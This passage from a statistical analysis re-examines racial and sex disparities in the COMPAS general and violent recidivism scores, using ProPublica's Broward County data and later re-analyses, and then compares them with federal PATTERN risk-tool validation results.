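| Share flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 20.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 38.4% | 62.6% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 21% | 17% |
| Outcome rate among people with a low label | 35.0% | 28.8% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.61 | 2.23 | 1.62 | 2.03 |

*Predicting Crime*, a chapter in the programming course Elements of Data Science, reproduces the general recidivism counts exactly from the public file. The disagreement over the general audit has been about how to interpret the numbers and how ProPublica chose the sample, not about the arithmetic.

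### The racial gap on both scales

ProPublica's main finding about race held for both outcomes. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants, and among those with no violent rearrest, slightly more than twice as often. The gap was 21 percentage points on the general scale and 20 on the violent scale.

The gap in false negative rates was in the opposite direction and was slightly wider for violent recidivism, at 24 percentage points compared with 20 for general recidivism. Only 206 white defendants had a violent rearrest, so their false negative rate of 62.6% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 7 points. Even so, the 24-point gap is about six times its standard error.

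The main counterargument, that a flag was about equally likely to be correct for Black and white defendants, also held for both outcomes. On each scale, the PPV was about 4 percentage points higher for Black than for white defendants. Each gap is about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

On both scales, Black defendants with a low label also had the outcome more often than white defendants with a low label. Some difference would appear even if each score meant the same thing for both groups, because a low label covers scores from 1 to 4 and the groups were spread differently across those scores. The difference alone therefore does not show that the scales underpredicted for Black defendants relative to white ones. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example for a fairness-testing toolkit, uses a slightly smaller version of the general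 sample. Among defendants with a low label in that sample, 43% of white defendants and 27% of Black defendants had a score of 1.

So the disparity in false positive rates was large with either outcome, and the difference in PPV was small. But ProPublica changed the score and the outcome together and never published a test of the general scale on violent rearrest, so the gaps might be similar only because the effects of the two changes cancelled out.

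### How the gap in base rates changed

Black defendants had higher base rates for both outcomes. The gap was 12.1 percentage points for any rearrest and 4.8 for violent rearrest, but the ratio of the rates was higher for violent rearrest (1.53, compared with 1.31). The odds ratios were nearly equal, at 1.63 for any rearrest and 1.62 for violent rearrest.

By Chouldechova's identity, if PPVs and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.63 times that for white defendants on the general scale and 1.62 times on the violent scale. The actual ratios were 1.91 and 2.07, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black recidivists than of white recidivists. The ratio was higher on the violent scale even though the gap in recidivism rates, in percentage points, was less than half as large.

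The odds ratios match almost perfectly partly by luck. There were so few violent rearrests that the 95% confidence interval for the violent odds ratio runs from about 1.36 to 1.93. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that ProPublica's two-year files include too many recidivists, which inflates the base rates and PPVs but barely affects false positive and false negative rates.

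### Why the PPV fell from 61% to 20%

Across all defendants, 61% of the general scale's flags and 20% of the violent scale's flags were correct. Angwin and colleagues called the score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" for crime in general and "remarkably unreliable" at forecasting violent crime. A reader would probably conclude that the violent scale was a much worse predictor.

Nearly all of the 42-point fall in PPV comes from the lower base rate, which was 45.1% for any rearrest and 11.4% for violent rearrest. The two scales had similar likelihood ratios. People with a new arrest were 1.94 times as likely to have a general flag as people without one, and people with a new violent arrest were 1.89 times as likely to have a violent flag as people without one. At the violent base rate, a flag with the general scale's likelihood ratio would have a PPV of 19.9%, close to the violent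 scale's actual PPV of 19.6%.

The coin-flip comparison is also misleading. If the county had flagged people by tossing a coin, about 45% of its flags would have been right for any rearrest and about 11% for violent rearrest. By comparison, both scales had some value, though not much. Defendants flagged by the general scale were 2.0 times as likely to be rearrested as those it labeled low risk. The corresponding ratio for the violent scale was 2.5, so it did better by this measure, despite being described as unreliable.

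The two scales also ranked people about equally well. ProPublica reported a concordance, or c-index, of 63.6% for the general scale's three labels and 65.1% for the violent scale. Using the general scale's full range from 1 to 10 raised its concordance to 66.4%. Northpointe had found a concordance of 68% in its own study. That figure can't be compared with ProPublica's 61%, which is a PPV, although *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the two as similar.

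Risk labels that don't show the base rate can matter in court. Angwin and colleagues describe Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. COMPAS rated him a high risk for violence and a medium risk for general recidivism. The judge said the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", rejected a plea deal in which the prosecutor had recommended a year in jail, and sentenced him to two years in prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months. Because violent rearrest is much rarer than rearrest for any crime, Zilly's "high" label for violence may well have meant a lower chance of rearrest than his "medium" label for general recidivism.

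### A stricter cut-off, and a different comparison group

When ProPublica counted only defendants labeled high risk on the general scale as flagged, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, while the ratio grew from about two to about three. Pollanen later applied the same stricter cut-off to the violent scale and found rates of 14.2% and 4.9%, again a ratio of about three.

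Pollanen also found a PPV of 47% for the violent scale, more than twice ProPublica's 20%. The stricter cut-off explains only part of the difference. Pollanen also used a smaller public file of 4,743 people, in which the base rate of violent rearrest is 17.3% rather than 11.4%.

The two base rates differ because of how each sample treats people with only non-violent rearrests. The smaller file seems to leave them out, since about 3,920 people in it had no violent rearrest, close to the 3,963 people in the general audit who had no new arrest at all. ProPublica's violent table has 5,718 people without a violent rearrest, so roughly 1,750 of them must have had a non-violent one. The code in *Chapter 4 Bias in the algorithm*, a re-run of the analysis by UC Berkeley's D-Lab, confirms that the table kept anyone who had no violent rearrest and had been free for more than two years.

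Dropping people with only non-violent rearrests makes a violence score look better, because the score probably flags them more often than people with no new arrest. But they belong in an audit of violence prediction, since a judge can't know that a defendant's next arrest will be for theft rather than assault.

Even the larger violent recidivism table omits 760 people who are in the general table, probably because they had a non-violent rearrest and less than two years out of custody. Counting them as people without violent recidivism would lower the violent base rate from 11.4% to 10.2%.

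### Who got a higher score after controls

ProPublica also asked whether defendants with similar records would get different labels. For each scale, it fitted a logistic regression, which models how several factors together change the odds of a yes-or-no result, in this case a medium or high label. The factors were sex, race, age in three bands, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanor or a felony, and whether the person later had the outcome.

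The published coefficients give the chance of a flag for any type of defendant. The table starts with a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not later have the outcome. Each later row changes one thing about him.

| | Chance of a general flag | Chance of a violent flag |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 17.9% | 9.6% |
| Black instead of white | 25.9% | 17.0% |
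| Woman instead of man | 21.3% | 4.9% |
| Under 25 | 44.6% | 71.2% |
| Over 45 | 5.3% | 1.8% |

The finding on sex reversed between the two scales. Women were 19% more likely than comparable men to be flagged for general recidivism but about half as likely to be flagged for violent recidivism. The two coefficients differ by about six standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

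On the general scale, women's higher scores overstated their risk relative to men's. Among defendants labeled high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men were arrested again within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. ProPublica published no such comparison for the violent scale, so its figures can't show whether women's lower violent scores matched their actual risk.

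The violent scale doesn't use sex as an input, but it does use a person's history of violence. ProPublica's regression counted all prior offences alike, so if women in Broward had fewer past violent offences than men with equally long records, that alone could produce lower violent scores for women after these controls.

**Age.** Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as those aged 25 to 45 to be flagged as at risk of general recidivism. For violent recidivism, ProPublica wrote "6.4 times more likely", which means 7.4 times as likely. The formula in Berkeley D-Lab's *Chapter 3 Bias in the Data (Risk of Violent Recidivism Analysis)* gives the same result. In the model, a young white man with a felony charge, no record and no later arrest had a 71% chance of being labeled medium or high risk for violence.

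Two of the violent scale's five inputs are ages (current and at first arrest), and someone under 25 must have low values for both. Giving youth some extra weight is reasonable when predicting violence, since among the prisoners released in 1994 the difference between young and older people was larger for violent rearrest than for rearrest for any offense. But ProPublica didn't report violent rearrest rates by age, so its analysis can't show whether a weight this large was justified. If the Black defendants in the sample were younger on average, the heavy weight on age would also widen the racial gap in violent flags.

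Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to be flagged as at risk of general recidivism, and 77% more likely to be flagged as at risk of violent recidivism. These figures became the best-known comparison between the two scales, and they seem to show that the violent scale disadvantaged Black defendants much more than the general scale did.

These percentages apply only to the starting case. For defendants who are under 25 but otherwise the same, the model puts the chance of a general flag at 56% for Black men and 45% for white men, a relative difference of 27%. The chances of a violent flag are 83% and 71%, a relative difference of only 16%. The general scale now has the larger gap, whereas the violent scale did in the starting case, because raising a 71% chance by 77% would take it above 100%.

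Odds ratios avoid this problem. They are 1.61 for the general scale (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 1.8) and 1.93 for the violent scale (about 1.6 to 2.4). The intervals overlap considerably, and the coefficients differ by about 1.4 standard errors if the two samples are treated as separate. The evidence for an adjusted racial gap on each scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the gap was larger on the violent scale.

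### What the regressions leave out

The adjusted gaps don't isolate an effect of race, although Angwin and colleagues described the test that way. Race isn't among the 137 questions behind the COMPAS scores, so any gap must come from differences in other answers, and the regressions control for only some of these. They omit, for example, drug use, which counts toward the general score, and past violence, which counts toward the violent score. A racial gap that comes from those factors may still be unfair, but the argument can't be that COMPAS treats people with identical answers differently.

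The age bands are a further weakness, especially for the violent scale. The regression treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, but the violent scale scores them very differently. If Black defendants within a band were younger, or had their first arrest earlier, the race coefficient would include some of the effect of age.

The two regressions also cover different groups of people. The general regression has 6,172 defendants, of whom 3,363 had no new charge. The violent regression has 4,020 defendants, of whom 3,368 had no violent rearrest. Because 3,363 and 3,368 are so close, the violent regression must have left out nearly everyone with only non-violent rearrests, as the smaller public file did. Its 77% therefore comes from comparing violent recidivists with people who had no new arrest, which is a different population from the one behind the violent scale's false positive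 rates of 38.1% and 18.5%.

### Whether a score separated Black and white defendants equally well

ProPublica's last comparison used a Cox model, which compares how quickly groups reach an event when people are followed for different lengths of time. Because this method doesn't need two years of follow-up for everyone, the general recidivism analysis could cover 10,314 defendants. Those with a high label were rearrested at 3.5 times the rate of those with a low label. Northpointe had reported 5.6 times in its own study.

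ProPublica tested whether the labels worked equally well for each race by adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of a high label differ between groups. White defendants with a high label had new arrests at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants with a low label, compared with 2.99 times for Black defendants. The difference had a p-value of 0.057, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. ProPublica concluded from this that the score performed differently across racial groups, but such a borderline result is too weak to support that conclusion.

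In the same model, Black defendants had new arrests at 1.32 times the rate of white defendants among people labeled low risk, and at 1.09 times the rate among people labeled high risk. The general scale therefore distinguished less sharply among Black defendants than among white defendants, which is consistent with Black defendants' lower likelihood ratio in the contingency tables.

The interaction was not statistically significant on the violent scale, and ProPublica took this to mean that the scale's labels worked similarly for both races. But the contingency tables contain 3,251 people with any rearrest and only 736 with a violent one. The standard error grows roughly with the square root of that ratio, so it would about double. An interaction as large as the general scale's would then be smaller than its standard error, with a p-value near 0.4. The violent likelihood ratios, 1.62 for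 Black defendants and 2.03 for white defendants, still point to a weaker signal for Black defendants. ProPublica's data are therefore consistent with a real difference on both scales that was too small to detect for the rarer outcome.

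## What later re-analyses of the COMPAS data changed

ProPublica put its Broward County files online, and researchers have reused them since. Some defended COMPAS using different measures, one found a mistake in how ProPublica built its samples, and others tried new groups and cut-offs. The results for violent rearrest are the hardest to compare because the researchers used different sets of defendants.

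### The case that both scales were fair

In a technical reply published in July 2016, Northpointe claimed "accuracy equity", meaning that each scale ranked recidivists above non-recidivists about equally well for Black and white defendants, as measured by AUC. It also claimed "predictive parity", meaning that flags were about equally likely to be right for both groups. The company changed its name to equivant in 2017. In *Response to ProPublica*, a short summary of the reply, it describes the general and violent scales as "equally accurate for blacks and whites" and objects that ProPublica used error rates that took no account of the groups' different base rates.

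For both scales, Chouldechova's identity implies that unequal base rates could account for most of the disparity in false positive rates, but not all of it.

Northpointe preferred to report the false discovery share. Like the PPV, this share differed by only about 4 percentage points between the groups on each scale.

The claim of equal accuracy is weaker for the violent scale than for the general scale if accuracy means the share of people classified correctly. Barenstein calculated this share for the general scale and found 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. ProPublica's counts for the violent scale give 62% and 78%. Northpointe criticized ProPublica for omitting this measure, but including it for the violent scale would have weakened Northpointe's case, although it is a poor measure for a rare outcome.

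The AUC results support Northpointe more than ProPublica. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a September 2016 rejoinder to ProPublica, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel tested COMPAS scores for Black and white defendants on both outcomes, using 5,278 people for any rearrest and 3,967 for violent rearrest.

| | Any rearrest: Black | Any rearrest: white | Violent rearrest: Black | Violent rearrest: white |
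|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Base rate | 52% | 39% | 21% | 12% |
| Outcome rate, low label | 35% | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Outcome rate, medium label | 56% | 53% | 27% | 22% |
| Outcome rate, high label | 75% | 73% | 47% | 38% |

Neither difference in AUC was statistically significant. Flores and colleagues then applied a test for bias from educational testing. If a score means the same thing for both races, adding race to a model that contains the score shouldn't improve its predictions, nor should letting the score's effect differ by race. Black defendants had 45% higher odds of any rearrest than white defendants of the same age and sex. Once the model included the score, the difference fell to 9% and was no longer significant. Each extra point on the ten-point score raised the odds by about 30%, with almost no difference between the races. The models of violent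 rearrest led to the same conclusion.

These results are good evidence that the scores were roughly calibrated by race. Flores and colleagues took them as a refutation of ProPublica, but calibrated scores can have very unequal false positive rates when base rates differ. They also argued that merging the medium and high labels discredited the error rates, but the racial gap in false positives remains when only the high label counts as a flag.

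In the models for any rearrest, women had about 40% lower odds than men of the same age and race with the same score, a result that Flores and colleagues don't discuss. The general scale therefore overpredicted for women relative to men, as ProPublica's figures for the high label had suggested.

### Recidivists with too little follow-up

Northpointe and Flores and colleagues both used ProPublica's files as published. In 2019 Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working independently, counted the people in the two-year file by COMPAS screening date. ProPublica had collected arrest records up to April 1, 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 had two full years of follow-up. Barenstein found that the file still included people screened after that date, through the end of 2014.

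The cause was ProPublica's inclusion rule, which kept people if it had followed them for two years or if they had been rearrested within two years. Suppose deputies screened two men in November 2014. Police rearrest one in January 2015, and he stays in the file as a recidivist. The other has no new arrest by April 2016 and is left out because his two years aren't over. As a result, everyone in the file who was screened in the second half of 2014 is a recidivist.

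Of the 3,251 recidivists in the general file, 998 had a screening date after the cut-off. Removing them lowers the share of people rearrested from 45.1% to 36.2% (2,253 of 6,216). Barenstein checked this with a survival analysis, which can include people with shorter follow-up. He estimated a two-year rate of 34% in the fuller set of 10,331 defendants, 37% in his corrected file and 46% in ProPublica's.

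| General scale, any rearrest | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| PPV | 61% | 52% |
| Outcome rate among people with a low label | 31% | 24% |
| Base rate, Black / white | 51% / 39% | 43% / 30% |
| PPV, Black / white | 63% / 59% | 55% / 49% |

The false positive rate can't change, because it depends only on people without a new arrest, and ProPublica had selected them correctly. The false negative rate hardly changed, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the extra recidivists and 63% of the others. AUC barely changed for the same reasons. But the extra recidivists distort any figure that combines people with and without the outcome, such as the base rate, the PPV and the rearrest rate for each score.

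The correction therefore does not change ProPublica's main finding, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. It slightly weakens Northpointe's, because the gap in PPV grows from about 4 percentage points to 6, with flags on the general scale correct more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Calculated from Barenstein's rates, the new gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, compared with 1.9 before, so chance is no longer a good explanation for it.

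Barenstein reports that the violent data have the same fault, but he gives no corrected figures. The code reproduced in Berkeley D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm* confirms that the violent table includes people with a violent rearrest within 730 days, no matter how recently they were screened, plus everyone followed for longer than 730 days. If people screened late make up the same share of violent recidivists as of all recidivists (31%), removing them would lower the violent base rate from 11.4% to about 8% and the violent scale's PPV from 20% to about 14%. These are rough estimates because the shares may differ.

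Barenstein also noticed that ProPublica calculated each person's age as of April 2016, when it collected the data. Screenings took place between January 2013 and December 2014, so the ages are roughly one to three years too high. Some people who were under 25 at their screening therefore count as 25 or older in ProPublica's regressions. This matters most for the violent scale because it weights age heavily.

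### Three files for one violent outcome

The violent results come from three different sets of people.

| People | Violent recidivists | Base rate | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,454 | 736 | 11.4% | ProPublica, for error rates and PPV |
| 4,743 | About 820 | 17.3% | Pollanen |
| 4,020 | 652 | 16.2% | ProPublica, for its regression; Hamilton, for Hispanic defendants |

The counts suggested that the two smaller files leave out people whose only new arrests were for non-violent offences. Barenstein confirms that the smaller violent file ProPublica released drops these people entirely, when it should have kept them and marked them as having no violent rearrest. ProPublica never released a ready-made version of the 6,454-person file, so researchers who download the violent data get the smaller file unless they rebuild the larger one from code.

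Flores and colleagues almost certainly used the 4,743-person file too. Their violent sample has 3,967 Black and white defendants. If it came from the file of 4,020, it would have left out only 53 people of other races, while the matching general sample has 894 such people. They call the predictor in both tests simply the COMPAS decile score, so it isn't entirely clear that they tested violent rearrest with the violent scale.

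Barenstein found a smaller flaw in the larger violent file, which still includes 719 people whom ProPublica removed from the general file because it couldn't find their case information. The violent table has 1,755 more people without a violent rearrest than the general table has without any rearrest. Up to 670 of these may be people with missing records, so between about 1,100 and 1,750 people had only non-violent rearrests.

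Dropping the non-violent recidivists raises the base rate by shrinking the denominator. ProPublica's data include 736 violent recidivists and 3,963 people who had no new arrest. The base rate is 15.7% among these two groups alone, compared with 11.4% when non-violent recidivists are included. The rest of the increase, to Pollanen's 17.3%, comes from about 84 additional violent recidivists, who may have been arrested for a violent offense after the two-year mark.

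The effect is larger for Black defendants because more of them had non-violent rearrests. In the same calculation, the violent base rate rises from 14% to 20% for Black defendants and from 9% to 12% for white defendants. The higher rates are close to the 21% and 12% in Flores and colleagues' table. Part of the large racial gap in violent rearrest in that table, and part of the gaps within the low, medium and high labels, therefore comes from removing people.

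Trimming can also reverse a comparison between groups, as it could with the earlier invented groups A and B. Group A had twice as many people with only non-violent rearrests as group B, and the score was built to predict violence.

| | A, everyone | B, everyone | A, trimmed | B, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |
| Violent base rate | 10% | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
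| PPV | 20% | 22% | 38% | 30% |

In the full sample, groups A and B have equal rates of violence, and A has more false positives. In the trimmed sample, A appears more violent, the groups no longer differ in false positives, and flags look more reliable for A than for B. An auditor using the trimmed sample could report that the score treats both groups alike, or even that it works better for A.

### Where a PPV of 47% comes from

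Pollanen tested COMPAS on the 4,743-person file and counted only people labeled high risk as flagged. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of violent recidivists and 9.2% of everyone else, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). The PPV was 47%. ProPublica, using a looser cut-off and a larger file, had found a likelihood ratio of 1.89 and a PPV of 20%.

The formula that links base rate, likelihood ratio and PPV shows how much each part contributes:

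| | Likelihood ratio 1.89 | Likelihood ratio 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate 11.4% | 20% | 36% |
| Base rate 17.3% | 28% | 47% |

Raising the base rate alone adds 8 or 9 percentage points to the PPV, raising the likelihood ratio alone adds 16, and raising both adds 27. The cut-off accounts for part of the rise in the likelihood ratio, but leaving out people with only non-violent rearrests probably raises it too.

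Flores and colleagues' violent sample gives a rough idea of the PPV in the trimmed file at ProPublica's own cut-off, which combines the medium and high labels. Across both races, 26% of people labelled medium and 45% of people labelled high had a violent rearrest, so the combined PPV must lie between these figures. It would therefore be at least 26%, compared with 20% in the larger file at the same cut-off. The 45% for the high label is also close to Pollanen's 47%, so there is little reason to doubt his figure for the file he used.

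The missing non-violent recidivists and the recidivists with late screening dates both push up the high base rate of 17.3%, and two years is a long follow-up compared with most pretrial releases. Pollanen suggests that the rate reflects a broader definition of violence than the violent felonies counted in pretrial statistics, but this is less convincing because ProPublica counted only five serious crimes as violent.

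Pollanen also applies the ratio of 4.3 to base rates more typical of the pretrial period and gets a PPV of 18% at a base rate of 5%, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%. If the make-up of the file means that 4.3 is too high for a full population of defendants, the true PPVs would be lower still, and his argument that high-risk labels for violence are usually wrong would be somewhat understated.

Pollanen also used the data to illustrate his theorem about policing. Black defendants in the file had an average of 3.54 recorded risk factors and white defendants 1.96, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio of their false positive rates was 2.9. He reads this as a sign that extra entries in people's records produce a more than proportional increase in false positives. The pattern fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because when one group's scores are higher on average for any reason, the ratio of false positive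 rates usually grows as the cut-off rises. On the general scale it grew from about two to about three. Pollanen makes no causal claim based on the comparison.

### Hispanic defendants on the two scales

Most re-analyses compare Black and white defendants. Hamilton's 2019 law review article, *The Biased Algorithm*, compared Hispanic defendants with everyone else on each scale. She analyzed 6,172 people for any rearrest and the trimmed file of 4,020 for violent rearrest. Hispanic defendants had lower scores on average. Their rate of any rearrest was 20% lower than that of other defendants, and their rate of violent rearrest was 41% lower.

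COMPAS ranked Hispanic defendants less accurately than other defendants for both general and violent recidivism. Their AUCs were significantly lower, and the average scores of recidivists and non-recidivists were about one point apart, compared with at least two points among other defendants. On the general scale, 57% of Hispanic defendants with a high label were rearrested, compared with 75% of others. On the violent scale, the difference was clearest in the medium label, where 8% of Hispanic defendants and 27% of others were rearrested for violence. Hispanic defendants with a medium label for violence were rearrested for violence less often than those with a low label.

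The results for general recidivism depend on the cut-off. When only high labels counted as flags, the general scale flagged 14% of Hispanic recidivists, less than half the share of non-Hispanic recidivists it flagged. When medium labels also counted, the share flagged was about 50% higher for non-Hispanic recidivists than for Hispanic ones.

Hamilton used the same kind of regression test as Flores and colleagues and found a different problem on each scale. For any rearrest, a rise in the score meant a smaller rise in risk for Hispanic defendants than for others (p = 0.015), but the groups' overall rearrest rates at a given score didn't differ significantly (p = 0.38). Hispanic defendants were rearrested for violence less often than others with the same score (p = 0.04), so the violence scale overpredicted for them, but the score's effect on risk didn't differ significantly between the groups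 (p = 0.143). These findings were much the same after controlling for age, sex and prior offences.

There are too few data to conclude that the choice of outcome changes the kind of bias. The general sample has only 894 people who are neither Black nor white, and about 10% of Hispanic defendants in the violent sample had a violent rearrest, so fewer than 90 people did. Spread over ten scores, such small numbers can produce strange results. Hamilton found no violent recidivists among Hispanic defendants with scores of 7 or 10, but high rates at 8 and 9. She treats this as evidence against the scale, but chance could easily produce much of it. A p-value of 0.143 in a sample this small also can't show that the score's effect was equal across groups.

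The trimmed file is another reason to be cautious about the violent result. Hispanic defendants had fewer rearrests of any kind, so trimming probably removed a smaller share of them than of other defendants. That would inflate the other defendants' violent base rate more and make Hispanic defendants look less violent than others with the same score. This could explain some of the overprediction Hamilton found, and repeating her test on the 6,454-person file would show how much. Her general results don't have this problem and are the stronger evidence that COMPAS worked less well for Hispanic defendants in Broward County.

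### What an audit has to disclose

Readers can compare two audits of violent rearrest only if they know how each one handled people whose only rearrests were non-violent. The simplest way to show this is to publish, for every score in each group, the number of people with a violent rearrest, with only other rearrests and with no rearrest. With such a table, a reader can test violent or general rearrest at any cut-off and see whether people with only non-violent rearrests were left out. ProPublica's tables have only two classes per outcome, which is why its PPV was so hard to reconcile with Pollanen's.

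The table needs clear labels for both the score and the outcome. A file on violent rearrest can contain both the general and the violent COMPAS scores, so an AUC for "COMPAS and violence" could refer to either.

Auditors should also state the last date on which someone could enter the sample and the date on which the arrest records end, so that others can check the follow-up rule. The same entry cutoff must apply to people with and without the outcome. Counting recidivists and non-recidivists by month of screening would have revealed the error in the Broward files, because the later months contain no non-recidivists.

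Auditors should list the offences that count as violent and report, for each outcome, how many people they removed for missing records. In the Broward data, the 719 people without case information are missing from one file but included in another, so ProPublica's general and violent tables don't cover the same set of defendants.

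## Prison and probation tools validated on both outcomes

Federal prisons offer a larger and cleaner test of the two outcomes than the COMPAS files from Broward County. PATTERN, the tool that Congress required in the First Step Act, has separate general and violent scales. Its reviewers test both scales on nearly everyone released in a given year and report results by race, ethnicity and sex. Their test of the violent scale includes people whose only rearrests were for non-violent offenses.

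The PATTERN results come from three National Institute of Justice reviews, each with a three-year follow-up. *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) covers people released in fiscal years 2014 to 2017. *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) covers 37,874 people released in 2018. The third, the 2023 review, covers 40,293 people released in 2019. In January 2026, it was the newest PATTERN review listed on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page.

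The Bureau began scoring prisoners with PATTERN in January 2020, after everyone in these reviews had left prison. The reviewers calculated the scores afterwards from prison records, so decisions based on PATTERN can't have affected the outcomes.

### How two scales become one risk level

The two scales for men use nearly the same facts but weight them differently. Criminal history here means the points that federal sentencing rules assign for earlier sentences.

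| Men's scales | General | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Under 26 (over 60 scores 0) | 35 | 20 |
| 13 or more criminal history points | 40 | 15 |
| Serious violence in the last five years | 7 | 14 |
| Current violent offense | 5 | 7 |
| 11 or more prison programs completed | −12 | −4 |
| Highest possible total | 109 | 71 |
| Lowest score rated medium | 40 | 25 |

Prisoners with eligible offenses earn up to 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of programs or approved activities. They earn 5 more days if their final risk level is minimum or low and their risk hasn't risen over two consecutive assessments. Because the final level is the higher of a prisoner's levels on the two scales, he must be rated minimum or low on both to qualify. The extra credit comes to about two months over a full year of participation.

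The general and violent scales put 88.5% of men in the 2019 group on the same side of the line between low and medium risk. Another 7.0% were above the line only on the general scale, and 4.5% only on the violent scale. Among men released in 2014 and 2015, 1.1% were above it only on the violent scale. That share grew because the Attorney General raised the general cut-offs in April 2022, from 33 to 40 for men and from 35 to 39 for women, but left the violent cut-offs unchanged.

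Suppose a 27-year-old is serving time for a violent offense. He has 2 criminal history points, committed serious violence seven years ago, finished high school, and has completed four programs. He has an untreated drug problem but no disciplinary reports. He scores 36 on the general scale, which was medium before the cut-off changed and is now low. But he scores 33 on the violent scale, which is high, so he does not benefit from the new general cut-off.

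### Base rates and accuracy

| Released in fiscal year | 2014–15 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general recidivism | 47% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Men, violent recidivism | 17% | 18.3% | 18.9% |
| Women, general recidivism | 31% | 31.2% | 31.4% |
| Women, violent recidivism | 5% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| AUC, men's general scale | 0.784 | 0.780 | 0.775 |
| AUC, men's violent scale | 0.767 | 0.769 | 0.770 |
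| AUC, women's general scale | 0.773 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| AUC, women's violent scale | 0.750 | 0.767 | 0.745 |

The AUCs for people released in 2016 and 2017 were similar, between 0.749 and 0.790. By this measure, PATTERN ranks people better than COMPAS did in Broward County, and its violent scales rank people slightly less well than its general ones. The PPVs differ much more between the two outcomes. Among people released in 2019 and rated medium or high, 68% of men and 61% of women had a new arrest or return to custody, while 32% of men and 18% of women had a violent rearrest.

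The ratio of the two base rates also depends on the length of follow-up. Among men in the 2019 group, general recidivism was 3.7 times as common as violent recidivism one year after release, and 2.5 times as common after three years. An audit with a short follow-up therefore makes violence look rarer relative to other rearrests.

The results for women's violent rearrest are imprecise. Among women rated high on the violent scale, 37% of the 2018 group and 21% of the 2019 group had a violent rearrest. The 2019 figure represents only 12 of 56 women, so the difference is weak evidence that the scale became less accurate. The scale also missed most women who had a violent rearrest, since 76% of them had a minimum or low rating.

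### Testing whether a score means the same thing for everyone

Black and white women released in 2019 had almost the same average general score (20.5 and 20.3), but 26.6% of the Black women were rearrested or returned to custody, compared with 34.2% of the white women. On average, the score therefore overstated Black women's risk relative to white women's.

Most groups have different average scores, so the reviewers need a regression to make this comparison. They use the kind of test that Flores and colleagues ran on COMPAS, known as a test for differential prediction. For two groups, write $s$ for the score, and let $g$ be 1 for Black people and 0 for white people. The model is

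$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = a + bs + cg + d(s\times g).$$

The reviewers first leave out the last term. The coefficient $c$ then measures the difference in intercept, which is the gap in log odds between Black and white people with the same score. The scale overpredicts for Black people relative to white people if $c$ is negative and underpredicts if $c$ is positive.

The reviewers then add the last term, whose coefficient $d$ measures the difference in slope. If $d$ is not zero, an extra point raises the odds by a different amount in each group. Once this term is added, $c$ gives the gap only at a score of zero.

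The reviewers convert $c$ into an average marginal effect, which is easier to interpret. They predict each person's chance of the outcome with $g$ set to 0 and again with $g$ set to 1, keeping the scores unchanged, and average the difference in percentage points. The effect is always relative to white people, so "overprediction for Black people" could equally be called underprediction for white people.

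Most of the differences were in the intercept. In the 2021 review, only 9 of 48 slope tests were statistically significant, and the effects were small. The later reviews found a few more exceptions.

The average error can understate the error at the cutoff between risk levels. For women released in 2014 and 2015, the general scale overpredicted recidivism for Black and Hispanic women by about 6 percentage points on average. At a score of 35, then the lowest medium score, the estimated chance of recidivism was 54% for white women and 44% for Black and Hispanic women.

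### Opposite errors on the two scales

According to a National Institute of Justice web page, the 2021 results showed that some general scales overpredicted recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people, while some violent scales underpredicted it for Black people and Native American men. The table gives the average marginal effects from all three reviews, in percentage points. Negative values mean overprediction relative to white people of the same sex, positive values mean underprediction, and "ns" means not statistically significant.

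| | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, general | −0.5 (ns) | −2.1 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −6.6 |
| Black men, violent | +5.0 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +3.7 | +4.9 |
| Black women, general | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −6.9 | −7.9 |
| Black women, violent | +1.2 | +2.1 | +0.5 (ns) | +1.0 (ns) | +1.6 |
| Hispanic men, general | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −6.0 | −4.3 |
| Hispanic men, violent | −0.2 (ns) | −0.6 (ns) | 0.0 (ns) | −0.9 (ns) | +1.3 |
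| Asian men, general | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −5.0 | −9.3 |
| Asian men, violent | −5.2 | −2.9 (ns) | −3.3 (ns) | +1.4 (ns) | −2.1 (ns) |
| Native American men, general | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +11.4 | +12.5 |
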